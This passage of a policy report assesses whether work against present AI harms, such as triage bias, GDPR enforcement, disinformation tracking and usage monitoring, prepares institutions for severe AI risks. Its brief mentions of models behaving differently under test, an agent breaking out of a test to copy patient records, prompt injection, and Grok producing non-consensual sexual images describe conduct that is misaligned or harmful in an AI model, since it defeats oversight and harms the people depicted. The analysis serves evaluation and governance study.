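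| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between formats, but emergencies were under-triaged three times as often in the worst format as in the best. In those four cases, most of the answers in the models' own words were conditional, such as advice to get seen today but go to the emergency department if ketones are high. Two of the six models acted as graders and had to convert each such answer into a single level. Every answer they counted as under-triage was only one level below emergency. A doctor who checked a small sample considered most of the advice safe and disagreed that the asthma case was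 a clear emergency, although the three doctors in the original study had agreed closely on their ratings.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it. The models also answered separately in each format, so some of the differences between formats may reflect real changes in the advice.

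Real conversations might not go better, though OpenAI's reply implies they would. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public medical scenarios and let some of them consult a chatbot. According to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the models' accuracy fell sharply when these users supplied the information, partly because the users left things out.

Newer models may be better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) reports that, on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The February study used different questions, so the 8% does not show an improvement on its 52%. OpenAI has also reported progress on its own health evaluations. The February team planned to keep testing updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's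 *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but no repeat of the full test on ChatGPT Health seems to have appeared.

Any such error rate should also be compared with human performance. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence*, nurses agreed with physicians on 53% of children, ChatGPT-4o on 76% and Grok 3 on 47%. A tool that makes many mistakes could still improve on current practice in one hospital and worsen it in another.

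### How tractable the problem is

Bias from a badly chosen target is fairly easy to find and correct, at least when conditions are as good as they were for Obermeyer and colleagues. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what its developer had trained it to predict, and could see from the hospital's records how ill each patient was. The vendor was willing to check the result on its own data. The remedy was also simple because it didn't require changing the model's structure or most of its training process.

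Outside researchers studying a consumer chatbot can submit questions, but they can't see the training data or find out whether the person who received the advice ended up in intensive care. The chatbot has no single prediction target that could be replaced to correct a bias, and the company may change the model before a study is published. Even for tools designed for clinics, there is little evidence from ordinary use. Of 22 studies of AI triage that Alamoudi and colleagues discuss, 19 used real patient data from hospitals or emergency departments, and none used real patient data from general practice. Few studies in the field report results by ethnicity or language, or track performance after deployment.

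Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that a difference of more than five percentage points between groups in the share of urgent cases a tool catches could prompt a review. This rule is sensible, but it needs far more data than most studies collect. The ChatGPT Health study had an uncertainty of about 11 points either way, so it could not have reliably detected a five-point gap.

Still, some remedies for language models look promising. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini detailed guidelines to reason through, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.67 of a level to 0.23. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* also found prompt changes and debiasing algorithms promising. Prompting can also reduce ordinary errors. With an added instruction to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored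 90% on the 60 cases, the highest score Fraile Navarro and colleagues recorded, though in a single run. All of these gains are on test cases, and, as with Optum's fix, it is uncertain whether they reach patients.

The most useful capacity this work builds may be skill in measurement. The nurses in Michigan could tell that their sepsis tool was going off too often, but nobody at a bedside could have noticed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Finding this out took linked records for almost 50,000 people and someone who thought to compare illness instead of cost. A hospital that does this regularly learns to question what a vendor's accuracy figure measures, to look at errors by group and to repeat the check when the software or the patients change. Such skills are not yet common. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou notes that research on clinicians and AI mostly asks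 whether they will accept a tool, and that hospitals seldom require or test the ability to evaluate one.

Auditors of language models learn skills closer to those that frontier testing needs. They learn to vary one detail while holding the rest fixed, to distrust a result that depends on the answer format, and to have people check the automated grader. A team testing whether a model would help with a cyberattack faces the same problems, and could badly misjudge the danger by scoring only a forced one-letter answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that advanced systems may behave differently under test. Counterfactual tests are designed to find this kind of effect, in which an irrelevant cue changes the output. But a triage model has no reason to hide its bias from the auditor, so this work gives little practice at testing a system that is trying to pass.

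## Privacy abuse: what regulators can detect and undo

Researchers who audit a triage tool often depend on the vendor's cooperation, which Optum gave but another vendor might not have. European data protection authorities can instead order a company to hand over records, stop using people's data or delete it. These powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. They are good candidates for use against later AI risks as well.

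### Four kinds of abuse

| Abuse | Who can detect it | What people can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on personal data without a lawful basis | The developer, or a regulator that obtains its records | The developer can delete the dataset, but the model keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains or deletes it |
| Revealing personal data | Anyone who sees the output, or researchers who probe the model | The company can fix the fault, but people who saw the data still know it |
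| Sexual images of real people made without consent | The victim or any viewer once someone posts the image; before that, only its maker and the service | Platforms can remove posts and block new images, but cannot recall saved copies |
| Inferring private facts or identities at scale | Almost nobody outside the organisation doing it | The organisation can delete its profiles, but not the copies it has sold or shared |

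The GDPR allows the use of personal data on six grounds, called lawful bases, one of which is consent. Many AI developers rely on another, "legitimate interests", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people whose data they use. An outsider can seldom judge whether a developer weighed them properly without seeing its documents.

Inference is the hardest privacy abuse to detect. A model might combine someone's anonymous posts about a commute, an illness and a local school to work out who wrote them, and the writer would notice nothing. AI agents add a similar problem, because an agent with access to one person's email also reads messages from people who have never heard of the agent.

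Unlawful training is the hardest privacy abuse to reverse. In November 2026 X confirmed that, at the request of Ireland's regulator, it had stopped training models on information about third parties gathered by its agent, Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that X had already used such material, and a pause does not remove it from a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said in December 2024 that they could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model, but none seems to have done this to a frontier model.

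### From complaint to appeal

A typical case goes through five steps:

1. Someone complains, a company reports a breach, or the authority opens a case itself. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new queries and complaints in 2025, up 45% in a year, which affected its response times, as Mondaq's *DPC publishes Annual Report for 2025* reports.
2. The authority demands documents and answers. If an organisation ignores it, staff may visit, as the DPC's did 13 times in 2025.
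3. The authority can order the company to change what it does, stop, or delete data. In an emergency it can do this before it has finished investigating.
4. It can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
5. The company can appeal to the courts.

Large fines often go uncollected. The campaign group noyb said in 2025 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued against major companies (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*). Orders can take effect sooner. The DPC enforced changes to children's default privacy settings on TikTok and Instagram while the companies' appeals were pending (IAPP, *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*). But court rulings can also put orders in doubt. In June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering a ban on TikTok's data transfers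 after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

### The 72-hour rule

Under the GDPR, an organisation that learns of a personal data breach must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, so a stolen laptop may count, but training a model on personal data unlawfully does not. The organisation can report what it knows and add details later. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them. It must keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

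Regulators have mostly learned about mundane failures from the notices. Half of the breaches that Irish organisations reported in 2024 came from sending correspondence to the wrong recipient, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. A regulator relying on news stories would probably have worried more about hackers. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, caused over a third of the 731 breaches reported in 2025 under the separate ePrivacy rules for telecoms. The DPC now considers multi-factor authentication, such as requiring both a password and a code sent to a phone, a baseline standard, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

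For companies, the deadline is probably most useful as practice. Someone has to know whom to call on a Friday night and make a decision with incomplete information. In the simple model described earlier, this practice raises e, the chance that a flag reaches a person with authority.

The rule still depends on organisations noticing and admitting breaches. The DPC has started checking whether they record the breaches they don't report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches likely to cause a high risk. That would reduce paperwork, but authorities would hear about fewer small failures, which are often the easiest to learn from.

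### Italy against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI fixed it, but ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban on the company's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of corrections, including an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI then restored access in Italy.

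The penalty took much longer. The Garante began formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without a lawful basis, failed to report the breach, told users too little, lacked age checks and never run the campaign. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI post a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

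The court considered only whether Italy had the right to decide the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and the DPC formally recognised that subsidiary on 15 February 2024.

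The Garante argued that it still had jurisdiction over violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on the European board's 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change occurs before a final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Dublin.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that the DPC will now take up the allegations, but the DPC does not appear to have published a decision on them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the annulled decision had been Europe's only final GDPR decision on generative AI.

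The Garante has kept issuing fines. In July 2026 it fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for failures that included a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. In November it fined Meta €805 million for reading images and videos in Facebook users' personal galleries without telling them, according to Adnkronos' *Il Garante della privacy italiano sanziona Meta per 805 milioni di euro* (2026). Meta also has its European headquarters in Dublin, so another fight over jurisdiction is possible.

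### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), by Suzanne Vergnolle, who studies platform law, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

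Ofcom, the British communications regulator, responded quickly under the Online Safety Act, which is not a privacy law. It contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*), then opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 16 January, X had said that Grok would stop undressing real people where this was illegal.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

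X's change was incomplete. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI, which develops Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could therefore pursue only the platform that spread the images.

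Ofcom then announced a behavioural audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. That month, Ofcom's chair told MPs that X "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In early December the Commission's investigation was still open, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was just taking effect.

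X had missed the problem in its own risk assessments. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A frontier developer could make the same mistake X made with Grok and leave its internal agents out of a safety assessment.

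The table counts days from the ChatGPT bug in the Italian case, and from the start of AI Forensics' sample in the British one.

| Step | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in the UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's first action | Day 10, emergency ban | Day 11, contact with X |
| Pressure produces a change | Day 22, ban suspended in return for corrections | By day 22, X promises limits on Grok |
| Formal proceedings | Day 312 | Day 18 |
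| Penalty | Day 593 | None announced by day 345 |
| Court judgment | Day 1,094, penalty annulled | None |

In both cases the regulator obtained a promise from the company in about three weeks, well before any penalty. But the time to an effective correction is still unknown for Grok, since the images continued after X's announcement. In the training-data case, nobody has ruled on whether a correction was due, and OpenAI has since replaced the models in question several times.

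### Staff and procedures

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) may have achieved its best results before products launched. Its supervision unit for multinational technology companies reviews planned products with companies that agree to take part. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) likens this arrangement to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms develop new products under a regulator's supervision. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services.

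The DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages their agents could read. It had raised the matter only "in recent weeks". If the companies keep their word, there will be no model trained on those messages to undo. This resembles a release gate, although the DPC would need its formal powers to stop a company that refused to cooperate.

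The DPC also received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators and reviewed 158 of their draft decisions, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. The Italian case shows a drawback of this cross-border system, since one dispute over who was in charge undid three years of work. Some authorities also have very little capacity for enforcement. Portugal's opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total, as PPC Land reports.

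The EU's AI Act gives data protection authorities some duties, but not over frontier models as such, because it leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission. For certain high-risk systems, including many used in policing, migration and justice, governments must appoint either the data protection authority or a similarly independent body as supervisor. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, becomes the authority that checks their AI systems, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

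Technical staffing is also a weak point. MLex's *Growing role as AI watchdog is 'defining feature' of 2025* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor set up an AI unit in 2025. But neither it nor the Data Protection Commission (DPC) seems to have published how many of its staff could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The DPC (2026) describes assessing "thousands of pages" of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents. This is useful, but a developer's paperwork may not reveal a model's hidden abilities. Ofcom's audit of Grok is closer to what frontier testing requires. Ofcom now has 450 people working on online safety, though most of them presumably don't work on such audits.

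### How far the powers carry over

The case for transfer is stronger here than it was for biased triage. Developers train nearly all frontier models on some personal data, so privacy authorities already have legal authority over these companies. The DPC has supervised AI work by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and DeepSeek, among others. Its staff know whom to call, what documents to ask for and which answers are evasive. A new frontier regulator would need years to build such relationships. It could also adopt the 72-hour rule almost unchanged for incidents unrelated to privacy.

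The argument against privacy enforcement as preparation for later AI risks is that privacy law covers only personal data. A model that helped attackers shut down a power grid could comply fully with the GDPR. If an agent broke out of a test and copied a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have to report the breach within 72 hours, but if the agent broke into a server that held no personal data, nobody would have that duty. Privacy law can also hinder safety by limiting the logs that companies may keep for monitoring. A legislature could widen privacy authorities' powers, but the authorities would then need engineers as well as lawyers.

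The powers to demand documents and order a halt therefore seem transferable to later risks, but the legal grounds for using them mostly don't. Fines take too long to help in an emergency, even where the process works. Italy's ban of March 2023 is the closest these authorities have come to halting a frontier model, and it took ten days and applied in one country. OpenAI could keep running ChatGPT elsewhere and training its successors, so a similar order would do little about a model that was dangerous on its developer's own servers.

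## Disinformation: what can be detected and what can be measured

Privacy regulators usually know which company they are dealing with, but people who fight disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive) often have to work out first who is behind it. AI companies now do much of this investigation themselves, because the people running disinformation campaigns use the companies' models to draft posts and sometimes internal reports.

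AI adds to disinformation in three main ways. In coordinated campaigns, one operator poses as many independent people or news outlets, and investigators can often find and remove the accounts. Deceptive synthetic media, such as a cloned voice, sometimes carries a technical mark that identifies it. Chatbots can change people's political opinions in conversation. Researchers can measure this effect in experiments but hardly at all outside them.

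### How investigators identify a campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake local news sites aimed at readers on six continents. The sites had invented journalists, and each had a matching account on X. Several clues connected them:

- On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.
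- Someone in France had registered the domains within a ten-week window, and most of the 250 or more X accounts that commented on the articles dated from June and July 2025.
- The sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment.
- One operator had used Claude to write and rewrite the articles, with prompts that all demanded the same format.

Some of these clues would mean little alone, because unrelated sites often share a hosting company and real newspapers publish the same news agency story within minutes of each other. Together, the clues led Anthropic to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, though Anthropic could not confirm who LKM's customers were.

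Language can also expose an operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel whose website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans had called that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

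Social media platforms can see posts and who reacts to them, while AI companies can see drafts, so each can give the other leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) credits Meta with the lead that exposed a user, probably in Russia, who was writing for Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian content for a local radio station.

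Most people who ask a chatbot to translate a political comment have no bad intentions, so a single request seldom reveals much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore favours examining patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

### How far the message travels

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed grading an operation by how far its message spreads, because a claim has to reach people before it can change their minds. Nimmo later joined OpenAI as an investigator, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use the scale.

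OpenAI described nine influence operations between February and October 2026. Its February report covered four, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two that probably originated in China. OpenAI described the fake Israeli think tank in August, then a Russian and an Iranian operation in October. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026), by the reporter Derek Johnson, covers the October operations. WDBO, a Florida radio station, also counted nine influence cases in Anthropic's September report. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, mostly for research, drafting and translation.

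| Category | How far the message has spread | Example | Rated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese-origin posts against US tariffs, with almost no engagement | OpenAI |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The 70 news sites, with at least 8,913 articles and few readers | Anthropic |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The fake Israeli think tank, promoted on Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | OpenAI |
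| 4 | Mainstream media | Fake Iranian journalists, with almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | OpenAI, according to Johnson |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people | A Russian-run research centre in Latin America | OpenAI, according to Johnson |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned | Nimmo |

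Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, in part because it could be used to produce propaganda cheaply, but low production costs don't guarantee readers. In its February report, OpenAI describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven posts with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers.

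The two October operations did better by relying on other people's credibility. The Russian group ran a research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation placed stories in real outlets under the names of at least seven invented journalists, although Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

The scale can mislead about audience size. Two of the campaigns in OpenAI's February report reached the low end of Category 4 because some news sites in Argentina and Africa carried their articles, even though one campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The operation with the 150,000-view post stayed in Category 3. OpenAI also counted fact-checks and official denials as signs of the October operations' impact. These responses show that a story has spread, but they also tell people it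 is false.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a different criticism, that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and misses those that do not need wide exposure. A fake account that slowly wins the trust of one online community may never appear in a newspaper. One of the paper's examples is an influence-for-hire business, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share real people's posts. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), the business ran more than 100 such accounts and reached tens of thousands of real ones.

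None of this measures belief. Nimmo gives the example of two opposing rallies that Russian operatives organised in Houston on the same day in May 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders could not tell whether the operatives had succeeded, because they did not know what the operatives wanted. Opinion polls are not much help either. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, too large to detect a campaign that moved half a per cent of voters, and many other things change opinion in the same weeks.

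### Marks on synthetic media

During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the Russian group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Listeners had no easy way to check whether the recording was real. Technical marks are meant to help in such cases.

A provenance mark is a signed record of where a file came from. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or an AI image generator attaches a description of how it made the file, and editing software can record later changes. A cryptographic signature makes tampering with the record detectable. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many platforms discard it when a user uploads the file. When The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight social media platforms in October 2025, only YouTube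 told viewers that it was not real. A missing record does not show that a file is fake, because most genuine files have none, and a file with a valid record can still appear with a false caption.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. For text, one well-known method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2023, works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into two halves.
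2. The model slightly favours words from one half.
3. A detector that has the key counts how many words come from the favoured half. A human writer will hit it about half the time.

If a text has T words and g of them are from the favoured half, the detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A higher z means that chance is a less likely explanation. Suppose the model picks favoured words 70% of the time. A 200-word article would then contain 140 favoured words instead of the 100 expected by chance. That gives a z of 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million human-written articles would score as high. A 20-word comment would contain 14 instead of 10, which gives a z of 1.8, and about one in 17 human-written comments would score as high. A platform that removed every comment with at least this score would remove many written by people.

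Many influence operations produce short comments, and their operators often edit the text. OpenAI found several who had removed em-dashes, or told ChatGPT to avoid them, to make text look human. A watermark can survive the loss of a few dashes, but rewriting the text with another model may destroy it. Operators can also avoid the watermark by running a model on their own computers, where they control the settings.

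Marks therefore work best for people who want others to trust their content, such as a news agency that signs its photographs. They do much less against someone determined to deceive, and nothing against old footage with a false caption or the think tank's copied articles.

### Persuasion by chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest test of political persuasion by AI. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, people whom a model had tried to persuade agreed with its position about 9 points more, on average, than a control group did. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of about 16 points. Over a third of the effect remained a month later.

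Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make models persuasive, mattered less than expected, as did using larger models. Post-training, the additional training that shapes how a model behaves, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both worked by getting the model to supply more information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

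Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found smaller effects on a real choice in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Shortly before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is still larger than the effect researchers usually find for political advertisements.

These experiments are strong because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But they measured what people said after agreeing to a conversation. A propagandist first has to get somebody to talk, which an account whose posts get 57 views will struggle to do.

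A popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, since people come to it with questions. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting. Most users wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding. The experiments may therefore give more reason to worry about whoever trains or instructs a widely used chatbot than about troll farms.

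### Coordinated swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that mimic human social behaviour and adapt as they go. Such a swarm could combine the persuasive power of a chatbot with the reach of a coordinated campaign. The group of 22 includes Nick Bostrom, known for work on long-term risk, and the journalist Maria Ressa, so the warning has support from both sides of the older divide between those focused on present-day harms and those focused on long-term risks. *Science* published the paper in January 2026.

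*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, defines a swarm more strictly. The agents must keep partly persistent identities, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue an influence goal with some autonomy. A group of fake personas that people largely direct does not qualify. According to the paper, the components are emerging, but fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

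The closest known cases fit that assessment. The 2025 influence-for-hire business let Claude make tactical decisions but pursued its clients' political aims. In 2026 Anthropic removed a platform that used about a thousand fake accounts and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform's builders to a Turkish technology company. They marketed it as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no sign that it had reached real communities and rated it Category 2.

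Swarms would make detection harder even if they were no more persuasive. Near-identical articles and a three-minute burst of publishing helped expose the 70 news sites, but a competent swarm would vary its wording and timing. Investigators would then have to rely more on clues such as shared hosting and payments, or on the AI company's logs, which would not exist if the swarm ran on someone else's model.

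### Removing accounts and judging content

Companies regularly remove accounts and name operators, but stopping an operation is harder. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found posts that matched the campaign, but the most popular image on one art-sharing site had 108 views, and most posts elsewhere had no reactions.

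The size of the remaining problem is unknown. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, describes reports from companies and independent monitors as offering "a glimpse" of foreign tactics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analysed, which would be about five. The low rate is reassuring about ordinary users but is a poor measure of campaigns, since a single Claude account was enough to supply 70 websites.

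What counts as disinformation is also contested. Accounts in one of the Chinese-origin campaigns in OpenAI's June report complained that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and linked to legitimate news stories. Many Americans have similar worries. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more people would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. The deception was that the accounts posed as Americans. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate, but it depends on new data centres, so it was judging criticism of its own industry.

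Companies can reduce this difficulty by judging behaviour, such as fake identities and hidden coordination, instead of opinions, but somebody still has to choose which networks to investigate. A critic quoted by WDBO objected to AI companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Outside researchers could check those judgments, but several organisations that did this work have closed.

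It is fairly easy to find and remove the accounts behind coordinated campaigns, but nobody can yet show how much removing them protects people's beliefs or votes.

### What a severe-risk team could use

The World Internet Conference report lists capabilities for protecting public information but matches none of them to catastrophic risks. The work of the Anthropic team that removed the influence operations suggests that this is too pessimistic. The team also investigated hacking, biological misuse and weapons development, and described them all in the same report. Tracing an operator who hides behind false names and rotating accounts is much the same task whether they want to plant a news story or break into a power company. Some of these skills probably came from cybersecurity, so work on disinformation may maintain them more than it creates them.

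Sharing intelligence between firms should also carry over well to later risks. Anthropic published web domains and the identifier that tied the 70 sites to one account, so that other companies could search for them. According to Johnson, the Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic also linked the radio operator in its Central African Republic case to Politology. Two companies that compare findings like these can learn more about an adversary than either could alone, and the contacts between them would be just as useful against an adversary seeking help with a pathogen.

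The work gives no practice at testing a model for dangerous abilities or containing one. Its main remedy is to ban a customer, which is useless against an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own servers. It is also slow. The 70 sites published their near-identical articles in September 2025, but Anthropic's report covers only operations that the company stopped in December or later, at least eleven weeks afterwards. Investigators can watch an obscure propaganda network for that long without much harm while they map its accounts, but an agent that has broken into a hospital's network could do lasting damage in the first hour.

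## Monitoring AI systems in use

An AI company has to find a propaganda network among millions of daily conversations before investigators can trace it. Email and social media companies developed most of the methods for this years ago to catch spam, scams and abusive posts. Monitoring is therefore a good place to look for capacity that carries over from frequent harms to rare and severe ones.

### From log to ban

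| Step | What the developer does | What companies first used it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Stores conversations with the account and the time | Billing customers and tracing software faults |
| Automated classifiers | Score each message for signs of a particular harm, and sometimes block it | Catching spam, malware and abusive posts |
| Grouping | Sorts conversations by topic or account to find patterns | Finding networks of fake accounts |
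| Human review | Reads flagged material and judges what the user is doing | Settling doubtful cases in content moderation |
| Account action | Warns, restricts or bans the user | Removing spammers and fraudsters |
| Feedback | Uses confirmed cases to improve the classifiers and sometimes the model | Keeping spam filters up to date |

A classifier in this setting is usually a model that looks for one kind of harm. Some detectors are simpler, such as YARA rules, which search for specified patterns in text or code. Security analysts use these rules to recognise malware.

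The record of a December 2025 hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains an example of the kind that Tokson and colleagues did not give. Royal Hansen, who leads security engineering at Google, described how the company tests its AI defences with simulated attacks and retrains them on incidents and user feedback. He called these "exactly the techniques" that Google had used for years to defend Gmail, its app store and the Chrome browser. Hansen also said that organisations could adapt old protections against SQL injection to the newer problem of prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and in prompt injection, text that a model reads contains instructions that hijack it. Hansen described transfer within his own company but gave no measurements.

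Grouping is newer, at least for chatbots. In 2024 Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that finds patterns without requiring anyone to read individual chats:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups that are too small to protect users' privacy.
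4. Analysts browse the groups, from broad topics down to narrow ones.

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use and misuse Claude. In September 2024 it exposed a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also showed that the ordinary classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers for pasting in their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players for asking about combat.

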